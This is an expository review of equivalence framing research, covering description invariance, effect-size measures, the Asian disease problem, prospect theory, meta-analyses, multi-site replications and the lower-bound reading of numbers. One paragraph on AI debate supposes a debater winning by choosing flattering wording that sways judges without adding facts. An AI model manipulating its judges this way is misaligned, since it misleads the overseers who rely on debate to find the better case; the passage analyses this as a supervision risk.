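# Equivalence framing effects in human judgment and how well they replicate

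## What equivalence framing is and how its size is measured

An equivalence framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts lead people to different choices or judgments. For example, a government can announce that 95 percent of the workforce has a job or that 5 percent has none. Anyone who knows one figure can work out the other, but Druckman (2001) notes in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* that people may think better of a new economic programme when they hear the first. Psychologists have studied such pairs since the early 1980s, mostly by giving each wording to a different group of participants and comparing the answers.

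### Description invariance

Such effects conflict with description invariance, the principle that a preference or judgment should not change when only the description changes. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, a 1986 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, states it as a condition on any theory of rational choice: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". By then, theorists had given up other parts of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, when experiments went against them, but none had given up invariance. Most had never stated it as an axiom, because they had built it into their notation.

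Tversky and Kahneman's first counterexample came from a 1982 study of lung cancer treatments. Some respondents read that of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 people having radiation, all live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Other respondents read the same statistics as deaths: with surgery, 10 die during the operation or its aftermath and 66 have died by five years, while with radiation, none die during treatment and 78 have died by five years. The share favouring radiation was 18 percent among those given survival figures and 44 percent among those given mortality figures. Cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 percent to zero evidently looks like a bigger gain than raising immediate survival from 90 to 100 percent.

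Another of their examples shows how a violation can leave people worse off. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000; the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73 percent) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When people saw the options already combined, they always chose the better pair.

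In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that two descriptions can be logically equivalent, meaning that each entails the other, and still give people good reason to answer differently. A patient who hears that 80 percent survive a treatment learns the survival rate, and also that the doctor chose to talk about survival. If doctors tend to do that for treatments they think well of, the choice of words is evidence about the treatment. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage, and hold that only descriptions that leak nothing relevant to the choice need produce the same answer.

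McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, which is that invariance presupposes that people have a complete ranking of their options. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 with no exact figure in mind. If a person's values don't rank two options, choosing one under one wording and the other under another is not a mistake by their own standards.

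Kahneman thought the decision maker should settle disputes about whether two versions of a problem are equivalent. He believed that people who see both versions want to answer them alike, but the data are less clear. In a 1993 study cited by McKenzie and colleagues, Deborah Frisch asked people who had answered two versions of the same problem differently whether the versions deserved the same treatment. In one experiment 69 percent said they did, and in another only 47 percent. A framing effect therefore shows how people behave, and whether it is also an error needs a separate argument in each case.

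### Equivalence, emphasis and the three types

Researchers use the word "framing" for two different things, and Druckman's distinction between them is now standard. Equivalence framing presents the same facts in two ways. Emphasis framing stresses different considerations, so the two messages differ in content. For example, a newspaper can treat a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or public safety, and its readers' opinions will differ accordingly, but nobody could derive one story from the other. Description invariance does not apply to such cases, because a reader who responds to a new consideration is responding to a real difference between the messages.

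Researchers also study emphasis framing more often than equivalence framing. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60 percent were classed as emphasis framing and only about 20 percent as equivalence framing. A general claim that "framing works" may therefore rest mostly on studies of emphasis framing.

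The line between equivalence and emphasis framing is not always sharp. In American surveys of the mid-1970s, 44 to 48 percent of respondents would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22 percent would "forbid" it. Druckman would count such pairs as equivalence framing if someone could show that the two questions are equivalent. Question order is a harder case. When pollsters asked whether the United States should admit Communist reporters, 36 percent said yes, compared with 73 percent of people who had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The wording was identical, but the earlier question had introduced a new consideration, fairness, and Druckman puts the case nearer to emphasis framing.

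Within equivalence framing, most researchers follow the typology of Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*. It has three members:

- **Risky-choice framing** words the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble either as gains or as losses, and affects people's willingness to take a risk. The best-known case is the disease problem, in which the outcomes are lives saved or lives lost.
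- **Attribute framing** describes one property of a thing by its positive or its negative share, such as beef that is 75 percent lean or 25 percent fat, and affects how people rate the thing.
- **Goal framing** argues for an act by the benefits of doing it or by the costs of not doing it, and affects how persuasive the appeal is.

Goal framing has the weakest claim to equivalence. A reader can work out one description of the beef from the other by arithmetic, but can't derive the harm of not acting from the benefit of acting, because "if you do this, you will gain" does not entail "if you don't, you will lose". Some pairs come close to equivalence. In a 1987 experiment that Druckman describes, some women read that examining their breasts raises the chance of finding a treatable tumour, and others read that not doing so lowers it. The second group was more likely to carry out the examination.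 Both messages compare examining with not examining. But if one message says that acting will make people feel fitter and the other says that not acting will make them die earlier, the consequences differ as well as the wording, and one message may persuade more people because of its content.

### What the two designs can show

Suppose 100 people read one wording of a problem and 60 of them choose option X, while another 100 people read the other wording and 40 choose X. This is a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one wording. If the researchers assigned people at random, the two groups are alike on average, and the 20-percentage-point difference comes from the wording or from chance.

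The result does not show which individuals would have changed their answer, or how many. At one extreme, 20 percent of people would choose X only under the first wording and everyone else would answer the same way under both. At the other, everybody would switch, with 60 percent choosing X only under the first wording and 40 percent only under the second. Either population would produce the same 60 against 40. Kühberger writes that about a quarter of the participants in the original disease problem "did not show a framing effect", because about three quarters in each group made the predicted choice. But each participant saw only one wording, so what they would have chosen under the other is unknown.

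A within-subjects design gives both wordings to the same people, usually with a delay or other tasks in between. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, did this with 292 Princeton undergraduates, who answered the two versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. Their first answers can be treated as a between-subjects experiment, in which 25 percent chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 57 percent when they were described as lives lost, a gap of 32 points. Across both answers, 72 percent of participants chose the same option twice, about 21 percent switched in the predicted direction, and about 7 percent switched in the opposite direction. The net shift within the same people was therefore about 14 points, less than half the gap between the groups.

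Seeing both versions evidently changes the task. LeBoeuf and Shafir also measured "need for cognition", a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. High scorers were more consistent across the two versions than low scorers (79 versus 65 percent), but the wording had affected their first answers just as much. They were better at noticing that they had seen the problem before. A longer delay makes that harder, and Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) showed 102 participants both versions of all three types of framing in sessions a week apart. Outside a laboratory, people usually hear only one description, so the between-subjects figure is the better guide for them.

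### Putting a number on the effect

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points, which is 20 in the invented example. It is easy to read, but it treats all 20-point gaps alike. A rise from 5 to 25 percent multiplies the share of people choosing the option by five, so it is in one sense much larger than a rise from 40 to 60 percent.

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing X under the two wordings. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, under the first wording and 40 to 60, or about 0.67, under the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the wording had no effect.

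Cohen's *h* handles the problem differently, by stretching the scale near 0 and 100 percent before taking the difference:

*h* = 2 arcsin(√*p*₁) − 2 arcsin(√*p*₂)

With *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.4, and angles in radians, this is 1.77 − 1.37, or about 0.40. The formula uses the arcsine because chance variation in a percentage is greatest near 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, and the transformation makes it roughly the same across the whole range.

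Many studies ask for ratings instead of choices, and for those the usual measure is *d*, the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations. To compare choices with ratings, researchers convert the odds ratio (OR) to *d* by the formula

ln(OR) = *d*π/√3

This conversion assumes that each yes-or-no choice reflects an underlying strength of preference, and that these strengths follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of π/√3, about 1.81. The logarithm of the odds ratio is the distance between the two groups on that scale, so dividing it by 1.81 gives the distance in standard deviations. In the example, ln(2.25) is 0.81, so *d* is about 0.45.

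| Measure | 60% against 40% | 25% against 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 20 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 6.33 |
| Cohen's *h* | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| *d*, from the odds ratio | 0.45 | 1.02 |

Near the middle of the scale, *h* and *d* are close enough for rough comparison. They diverge towards the ends, so it matters which one a study reports.

### Publication bias

Journals have long preferred statistically significant results, conventionally those with *p* < .05, so an average of published studies overrepresents such results. Suppose a change in wording shifts choices by 10 percentage points, and many small laboratories test it with 50 people per wording. With groups of that size, a difference must reach about 20 points to be significant. If only the laboratories that find a difference that large publish, the average published effect will be at least twice the true one.

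Analysts can try to correct for the missing studies, though the methods are disputed and the results are sometimes odd. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, which pooled over 100 framing studies, gave an average *d* of 0.31. A 2018 successor that corrected for publication bias gave 0.52. Kühberger takes the upward correction to mean that framing research has no such bias. That may be right, but the later analysis also added studies, so the correction cannot account for the whole rise.

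A multi-laboratory replication avoids the problem because the participating laboratories agree on one procedure in advance and the organisers count every result. Kühberger makes this point about the Many Labs project of 2014, which included a risky-choice problem. But such a project usually tests only one version of the materials, so the size of the effect under other versions remains unknown.

### A difference or a reversal

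In the original disease problem, most people chose the sure option under one wording and most chose the gamble under the other. Later studies have often found a difference without such a reversal, and researchers disagree about whether to call this a framing effect. In a 1993 experiment by Kazuhisa Takemura, 54 percent chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as gains and 81 percent when they were described as losses. Takemura did not consider this a framing effect, because most people chose the gamble both times. LeBoeuf and Shafir object that whether a change "straddles the 50% mark is beside the point", and that a move from 81 to 54 percent is arguably more impressive than one from 55 to 45.

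They are surely right about description invariance, because any reliable difference violates it. The 50 percent mark matters for the narrower question of whether choices fit prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, which predicts that people avoid risk when they see gains and seek it when they see losses. Kühberger imagines an experiment with 30 people per wording in which 10 choose the sure gain and 3 choose the sure loss. The difference is significant (*p* = .029), but two thirds of the gain group took the gamble that the theory predicts they would avoid.

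The same ambiguity arises with individuals, who may reverse their choice or only hold it less firmly. Mahoney, Buboltz and colleagues found in *Individual differences in a within-subjects risky-choice framing study* that personal traits seldom predicted reversals. When they also counted shifts in preference, risk-averse people and those who rely on intuition were more likely to show a framing effect.

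These distinctions have a practical use in AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, either a person or a model trained to imitate people, picks the winner. The designers want the side with the better case to win, but training rewards whichever side wins. Suppose that judges approve a piece of software 60 percent of the time after reading that it passed 95 percent of its tests, and 40 percent of the time after reading that it failed 5 percent. A debater arguing for approval could then gain 20 percentage points by using the first wording, without adding any facts, and training would reward that choice.

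## The disease problem and its replications

### The 1981 experiment

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the most famous framing experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes for fighting it. The questionnaire described the outcomes as lives saved for 152 students (the gain frame) and as lives lost for another 155 (the loss frame).

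| Frame | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Loss | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

Both rows describe the same two programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. This assumes that "200" means exactly 200, which some researchers dispute. Each programme saves 200 people on average, and a sensible person could choose either, depending on whether they prefer certainty or a gamble. That preference should be the same in both frames, yet the share choosing the sure option fell by 50 percentage points between them.

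Tversky and Kahneman wrote that they had seen the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, but they gave no figures. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports Kahneman's later recollection that Tversky also found it among public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned how inconsistent their answers were.

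Tversky and Kahneman (1980) reported a larger gap than the one published in 1981, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice*, a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research. Among other groups of students at the same two universities, 76 percent chose the sure option in the gain frame and 13 percent in the loss frame, a gap of 63 points. The cover story differed slightly, since only the 1981 version described the consequences as exact scientific estimates. Because both the students and the wording differed, it is hard to say why the gap shrank.

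One concern about the disease problem is that its choices are hypothetical. Researchers can't make those outcomes real, but Tversky and Kahneman could test choices with real money. They repeated the pair of simultaneous choices described in the previous section, in which most people end up with a combination that is $10 worse than another whatever happens. They cut the stakes to a fiftieth of the original amounts and let one in ten of the 126 participants play for real. Sixty percent of participants still chose the inferior combination, compared with 73 percent when the stakes were imaginary.

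### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Prospect theory splits a decision into two phases. People first represent the problem to themselves, which includes settling on a reference point, the outcome that counts as zero. They then evaluate each option by its gains and losses relative to that point. Wording can change how people represent the problem, and therefore what they choose. It has no role in standard expected utility theory, where the value of an outcome depends on the final state of affairs.

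In the disease problem, the gain frame encourages people to compare outcomes with the 600 expected deaths, so each survivor counts as a gain. The loss frame encourages them to compare outcomes with nobody dying, so each death counts as a loss. An outcome in which 200 people live and 400 die is therefore +200 in the gain frame and −400 in the loss frame.

The second phase depends on the shape of the value function. Its main property is diminishing sensitivity, which means that each additional unit matters less the further it is from the reference point. The difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses. Saving 600 people therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400.

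Tversky and Kahneman gave the function an explicit form in 1992, which Kühberger sets out:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains

*v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 produces the diminishing sensitivity. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as a gain of the same size, which is the property known as loss aversion. Both numbers are median estimates from choices between money gambles, so using them for human lives is an extrapolation. With the probabilities taken at face value, the four options come out as follows:

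| Frame | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 |
| Loss | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418 |

In the gain frame, the sure option has the higher value (106 versus 93). In the loss frame, the risky option has the higher value (−418 versus −439). The theory therefore predicts the reversal that Tversky and Kahneman observed.

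Loss aversion plays no part in the calculation, although people often use it to explain the disease problem. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss frame and neither option in the gain frame, so changing it can't change which option has the higher value. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates that puts the average factor at about 1.96. Both predictions would be the same with that figure, or with a factor of 1, which means no loss aversion. The predictions do depend on the exponent, because the two options would tie in both frames if it were 1.

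Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which the calculation leaves out. In the 1981 version, people underweight moderate and high probabilities but give a certain outcome its full weight. If a two-thirds chance counts as only 0.6, for example, the value of the gamble in the loss frame rises from −418 to about −376, and its lead over the sure option grows. In the gain frame, underweighting the one-third chance of saving everybody would make the gamble less attractive. The decision weights and the value function therefore both favor the gamble in the loss frame and the sure option in the gain frame, and Tversky and Kahneman relied on both.

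### What the theory leaves unexplained

Taken literally, the calculation implies that everybody will choose the sure option in the gain frame and nobody will in the loss frame. In fact, 72 percent chose it in the gain frame and 22 percent in the loss frame. Prospect theory has no error model to specify how often people will choose the lower-valued option, so it predicts the direction of the effect but not the observed percentages.

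Kühberger points out that researchers usually test prospect theory by comparing the results with a 50:50 split and counting a significant difference in the theory's favour. But the same results also differ significantly from the 100:0 split that prospect theory predicts if nobody makes errors, so by that test the 1981 data would refute it. The older expected utility theory does not really predict a 50:50 split, since it allows people to prefer certainty or risk as long as they do so consistently.

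The predictions depend on which error model is added. If people choose more consistently when the absolute difference in value is larger, the loss frame should produce the more lopsided split, because the difference is about 21 units in that frame and 13 in the gain frame. If proportional differences matter instead, the gain frame should produce the more lopsided split, because the better option is ahead by about 14 percent there and only 5 percent in the loss frame. The 1981 results can't show which model is right, because the majorities of 72 and 78 percent are too close together for samples of that size.

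Tversky and Kahneman called the theory approximate and incomplete, and said that it did not describe some individuals well. Later work supports this. Kühberger describes a 2023 study in which Huizenga and colleagues formalized four models of the effect and tested them against each other. A hybrid of several models fit most participants better than any single model did.

Two other findings do not fit the theory well. The first concerns small probabilities. According to the 1992 version, people give these too much weight, which is why a long shot at a big prize is attractive and a small chance of disaster is frightening. The framing effect should therefore reverse when the gamble's probabilities are low, with people taking risks for gains and avoiding them for losses. A 1999 meta-analysis by Kühberger and colleagues looked for this reversal and did not find it, and Huizenga and colleagues reported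 much the same.

The second comes from a 2013 experiment by Kühberger and Gradl, who had people rate each option on its own instead of choosing between them. The wording changed how people rated the sure option but had little effect on ratings of the gamble. Under prospect theory, both ratings should change, because the gamble is worth +93 in one frame and −418 in the other. The disease problem may therefore be more like the beef labels in attribute framing than its usual explanation suggests.

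These are problems for the explanation. Whether the effect itself is real is a separate matter, and there the evidence is much stronger.

### What the meta-analyses found

Early results were mixed. Heilman and Miclea list several studies that did not replicate the effect, including one by Fagley and Miller in 1987 and Takemura's experiments of 1992 and 1993. At least one of these, Takemura's 1993 experiment, failed to replicate it only by a strict definition, because it found a difference between the frames but no reversal of preference.

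Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, probably the first comprehensive one, pooled more than 200 effect sizes from about 30,000 participants. The average effect, weighted by sample size, was *d* = 0.31. If the shares choosing an option under the two frames are equally far above and below 50 percent, this is a gap of about 15 percentage points, less than a third of the gap in the original experiment.

The average is low mainly because the studies varied so much. Some were close copies of the disease problem, and others had little in common with it. They covered gambling, business and social dilemmas as well as health. Some researchers asked for a choice and others for a rating, and they introduced risk in different ways. Some showed each participant one frame and others showed both. The average therefore measures the effect of framing in a typical risky-choice study rather than in the disease problem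 itself.

In 1999, Kühberger and colleagues published a meta-analysis that included more than 40 studies with tasks resembling the disease problem. Across these studies, 63 percent of choices went to the sure option in the gain frame and 41 percent in the loss frame. On average, the studies found a modest reversal of preference. The gap was 22 points (*d* of about 0.5), less than half the 50-point gap in 1981.

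Neither analysis corrected for publication bias. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalyzed the 1998 data using p-curve, a method that estimates the size of an effect from how far below .05 the significant *p*-values fall. If there were no effect, these values would be spread evenly between 0 and .05. A real effect makes very small values more common, and for a given sample size, a larger effect makes this pattern stronger. Because the method uses only significant results, the analyst doesn't need to know how many nonsignificant studies went unpublished. The corrected estimate was *d* = 0.52, and a smaller analysis of studies published in 2016 gave 0.56.

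Kühberger concludes from the upward correction that framing research has no publication bias, but the correction could also arise because the true effect differs between tasks. Tasks with large effects produce more significant results, so a method that discards non-significant results mostly describes those tasks. On this reading, 0.31 could be roughly right as an average over everything researchers tried, and 0.52 as an average over the versions that tended to succeed. That would also explain why the corrected figure is so close to the one for disease-type problems.

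### Replications at many sites

Multi-laboratory studies provide better evidence because they avoid publication bias. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports the first Many Labs project, which tested 13 psychological effects, including the disease problem. A total of 6,344 people in 36 samples completed all 13 tests in one short computer session. Twenty-five samples came from the United States and 11 from other countries, and 27 were tested in a laboratory and nine online. In the disease problem, the researchers replaced the United States with the participants' own country and dropped the word "Asian", but changed little else.

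The effect replicated clearly, with a *d* of 0.60. That is about half the size of the 1981 effect, which comes to about 1.16 when converted from the chi-square statistic in the same way. Gaines states that the 99 percent confidence interval ran from 53 to 67 percent of the original effect, but this seems to be a misreading. With some 6,300 participants, the interval around a *d* of 0.60 runs from about 0.53 to 0.67, so those numbers are almost certainly values of *d*, not percentages.

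Kühberger translates a *d* of 0.60 into a rise from 36 to 64 percent, or 28 points. The sampling error in the 1981 study was about 10 points in either direction, so chance alone is unlikely to have turned a true gap of 28 into an observed gap of 50. Some of the shrinkage may come from familiarity, since the disease problem is now a textbook example. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) checked for this with another famous problem, the trolley dilemma, in which people judge whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five. The difference between two versions of the dilemma was smaller among people who already knew it (*d* = 1.20) than among those who didn't (1.47). But the original study had found 2.50, so most of the drop must have another cause.

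The disease problem's effect was unusually large in the original study and remained substantial after halving in replication. This is a good result by the standards of the field. Many Labs 2 tested 28 findings, and the median *d* fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

The COVIDiSTRESS survey, which an international group of researchers ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, included a classic version of the disease problem and produced a much larger dataset. Kühberger reports that Im and Chen (2022) analyzed answers from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries and found a Cohen's *h* of 0.61 (95 percent confidence interval 0.57 to 0.66). That is a difference of about 30 percentage points, almost the same as in Many Labs.

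Both projects used one version of the problem. A skeptic could say that they show only that people react to these particular sentences about 600 lives. DeKay and colleagues (2022) designed a study to answer that objection, which Kühberger also describes. They called it a metastudy. Instead of fixing the materials, they listed the features that an experimenter has to decide on, and then ran many small experiments with different combinations of them. They varied:

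- what was at stake (human lives, animals, crops or money)
- the amount at stake, from a tenth to ten times the base figure, which was 600 for human lives and $15,000 for money
- the probability, with 13 different values, written as a fraction, a percentage or in words
- whether the two options had equal expected value
- whether the safer option was certain or only slightly risky
- the order and layout of the options

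The gap averaged about 26 percentage points and held up across almost all of these variations. I think this is the most informative result on the list because it does not depend on a single text.

### A COVID-19 version that found little

Not every recent replication succeeded. In September and October 2020, Gaines put a modified problem to 1,000 respondents in the Cooperative Election Study, a large American online survey. Gaines reasoned that after six months of the pandemic, people would take a public health choice more seriously than students did in 1981, and might be less easily swayed by wording.

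Respondents imagined they were in charge of pandemic policy for their state. Ending all remaining restrictions would cause 600 deaths per week, and they had two options for loosening the rules more cautiously. In the gain frame, the first option "would save 200 of those 600 people" and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600. In the loss frame, the first would result in 400 deaths and the second had a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths. A third group read about both survivors and deaths.

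The sure option was about 5 points more popular in the gain frame than in the loss frame, and the difference was not significant (*p* = .23). The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the *p*-value, runs from roughly −3 to 13 points. It excludes the 28-point difference found in Many Labs, so the small sample alone does not explain the result. Gaines also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and it favoured "no difference" by about three to one.

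The cause of the failure is less clear. If taking the problem seriously protected people from the framing effect, the effect should have been weakest among those most affected by the pandemic. The observed gaps were larger in those groups. Among the 134 respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID-19, the gap was 20 points (66 against 46 percent), compared with 6 points among the 353 who said they did not. People who were losing sleep over the pandemic showed a gap of 14 points, and the rest showed a gap of 3 points in the opposite direction. None of the gaps in the more affected groups was significant, but they give no support to this explanation.

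The topic cannot be the whole explanation either. Gaines collected 11 other estimates from six articles on replications during 2020, some about COVID-19 and some about an unnamed disease. The topic made little difference to the estimates. None was as large as the 1981 gap, but most were at least as large as the gap in Many Labs.

The remaining difference is the wording. The gain frame mentioned "those 600 people" next to the 200 survivors, which made the 400 deaths easier to work out. Gaines acknowledges this but notes that the loss-frame results departed more from those of 1981. In the two subgroups just mentioned, 46 and 48 percent chose the sure option in the loss frame, compared with 22 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's students.

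The reference point may also have been different. In the original problem, the disease is coming whatever anyone does, so respondents can naturally count survivors as gains. In Gaines's version, the 600 deaths happen only if the government lifts its restrictions. Respondents who take the existing restrictions as the starting point could see deaths caused by loosening them as losses, even when the options are described as saving people. If so, prospect theory would predict little difference between the frames. This is speculation, but an experiment that changed only the cause of the 600 deaths could test it.

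### How much the effect varies

The last column gives the gap between the frames in percentage points, to make the results easier to compare. Where a source reports only *d* or *h*, the gap is converted from that value on the assumption that the two shares are equally far from 50 percent.

| Evidence | Reported result | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 307 students | 72% against 22% | 50 |
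| 1998 meta-analysis, many kinds of task | *d* = 0.31 | about 15 |
| 1999 meta-analysis, disease-type tasks | 63% against 41% | 22 |
| Steiger and Kühberger, corrected for bias | *d* = 0.52 | about 25 |
| First Many Labs project, 36 samples | *d* = 0.60 | about 28 |
| COVIDiSTRESS, 49 countries | *h* = 0.61 | about 30 |
| DeKay and colleagues, many versions | 26 points | 26 |
| Gaines, modified COVID-19 version | about 5 points | about 5 |

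A reasonable expectation for tasks like the disease problem is a gap of 20 to 30 percentage points between the two frames, rather than the 50 points given in most popular accounts.

Differences between tasks seem to matter more than differences between places. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the average effect ranged from a *d* of 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the features of the design. In the first Many Labs project, the framing effect varied no more across the 36 samples than chance would produce. Across the project's 13 effects, it made little systematic difference whether people took part in the United States or elsewhere, in a laboratory or online. However, the average sample had only 176 people, which is enough to estimate *d* to within about 0.3 in either direction, so moderate differences between sites could have gone unnoticed.

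The COVIDiSTRESS results are weak evidence that such differences exist. With more than 100,000 respondents, sampling error alone would give a confidence interval less than a third as wide as the one Im and Chen reported. Their interval is probably wider because their estimate allows the true effect to differ between countries. The average is still precise enough to rule out values near zero or near the original effect.

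Attempts to identify who is most susceptible to framing have mostly failed. Kühberger's review finds no consistent pattern for thinking style, numerical ability, personality, experience or nationality. A 2015 meta-analysis by Best and Charness, covering 18 studies and more than 3,000 participants, found that younger adults took somewhat more risks than older ones in the gain frame, mainly when small sums of money or large numbers of lives were at stake. Age made no difference in the loss frame. The circumstances of the decision look more promising as predictors than personal traits, because some experiments have found larger effects under time pressure and smaller ones when participants had to deliberate.

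### The shopping problem in Many Labs 2

Many Labs 2 includes a framing problem about shopping from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper. Readers often confuse it with the disease problem, which comes from the same paper.

In the original version, people imagine they are about to buy a jacket and a calculator. The salesman tells them that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, has the calculator for $5 less. For one group, the calculator costs $15 and the jacket $125, and for the other, the prices are swapped. The total is $140 for both groups, and the drive would save both $5. But 68 percent were willing to make the trip for the $15 calculator, compared with 29 percent for the $125 one.

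Prospect theory explains this by the same diminishing sensitivity, if people consider the calculator's price separately from the jacket's. With the exponent of 0.88, and before applying the loss factor, reducing a payment from $15 to $10 is worth about 3.3 units, compared with about 2.5 for reducing one from $125 to $120.

Klein and colleagues updated the prices and replaced the goods with a ceramic vase and a wall hanging. Among 7,228 participants, 49 percent said they would travel when the cheap item was on sale, and 32 percent when the expensive one was. The effect size was *d* = 0.40, and the odds ratio was 2.06, compared with 4.96 in the original. The effect replicated, but the study doesn't test whether people choose differently when outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. The shopping problem has no gamble in it, and both versions describe the same kind of saving. It also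 isn't a clear case of equivalence framing, because the two groups read different facts about which item was on sale.

The labels in secondary sources make the mistake easy. A help page for a statistical dataset, *55 effect sizes from Many Labs 2 replication studies*, describes its contents only as replications of the 1981 "framing effects". FORRT's entry on *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists four replications, all marked successful. One is of the shopping problem, and another is about how people value information they own. The other two, the first Many Labs project and a 2021 study by Otterbring and colleagues, tested the disease problem. The 2021 study found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases. Anyone who cites 0.40 as the replicated size of the disease effect, or counts four replications of it, has mixed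 up these problems.

### Prospect theory in 19 countries

A separate project, published in 2020, retested the 1979 paper in which Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory. The researchers gave 17 of its 20 choices between money gambles to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums to local currencies and incomes. When the data from all countries were pooled, 94 percent of the items matched the original results, and 12 of the 13 comparisons on which the theory is based replicated. As with the disease problem, the effects shrank, with 77 percent of the individual results smaller than in 1979. Replication rates in individual countries ranged from 69 to 94 percent.

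This strengthens one half of prospect theory's account of the disease problem. People in many countries tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. The other half is that the words "saved" and "die" move the reference point while the outcomes stay the same. Most of the comparisons don't test this, because they involved choices with different outcomes, such as winning money in one and losing it in the other.

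## Do the two wordings of the disease problem mean the same thing?

### What the sure option leaves out

The gain frame describes the sure option as "200 people will be saved" and leaves out the other 400, while the loss frame describes it as "400 people will die" and leaves out the other 200. Both frames describe the gamble completely, giving its two possible outcomes and accounting for all 600 people in each. The usual experiment therefore compares two incomplete descriptions of the sure option, one giving only the good part of the outcome and the other only the bad part.

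Readers can work out the unstated outcome by subtraction if they take the numbers as exact. If exactly 600 people are at risk and exactly 200 will live, then exactly 400 will die. The psychologist David Mandel calls this argument "proof by arithmetic". In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) objects that numbers in ordinary language often mean a minimum. If a job requires three years' experience, somebody with five can apply. On this lower-bound reading, "200 people will be saved" means at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" means at least 400 will die.

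That would make the usual choices reasonable without any appeal to reference points or attitudes to risk. Suppose a reader thinks the sure option in the gain frame will save 200 people and perhaps some others, or 250 on average. Likewise, "400 people will die" might mean 450 deaths on average, which leaves 150 survivors. The gamble saves 200 on average in both frames. Someone who only wants to save as many people as possible should then take the sure option in the gain frame (250 against 200) and the gamble in the loss frame (200 against 150).

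### Do people read the numbers this way?

In a 2014 experiment, Mandel gave people a version of the problem about 600 people stranded in a war-torn region and asked how they had understood the number in the sure option. Of those who saw the usual wording, 64 percent answered "at least", 30 percent "exactly" and 6 percent "at most". Of those who saw a complete description, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", 24 percent answered "at least", 59 percent "exactly" and 17 percent "at most".

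Mandel found a framing effect among people who read the number as a minimum and none among those who read it as exact. Overall, 76 percent had chosen the option that was better under their own readings of both. However, Mandel asked about the reading after the choice, so some people may have picked the reading that made their choice look sensible. Mandel also did not assign the readings at random, and people who read "200" as exact may differ from the rest in other ways.

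Some evidence avoids the first of these problems. In 1996, Jou and colleagues explained the numbers to participants by saying that the only cure came from a scarce substance and there was enough for 200 people. The framing effect disappeared. Mandel later used a similar story about 200 doses of vaccine. In the gain frame, 71 percent of people now took "200" as a maximum, while 64 percent in the loss frame still took "400" as a minimum. These readings are consistent, because if at most 200 people live, at least 400 die. The sure option is then equally unattractive in both frames, so the lower-bound account predicts no framing effect.

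Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, asked for estimates instead of choices. In three experiments with 902, 431 and 755 participants, people read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast could say it was likely that half would survive or that half would die. People who take "half" as exact should estimate about 500 survivors in both cases, while people who take it as a minimum should estimate more than 500 after the survival forecast and fewer after the forecast of deaths. The pattern for the minimum reading should reverse when the forecast calls the outcome unlikely. All three experiments supported the predictions of the minimum reading. People whose estimates fitted that reading also scored higher on numeracy in two of the experiments, so it doesn't look like carelessness.

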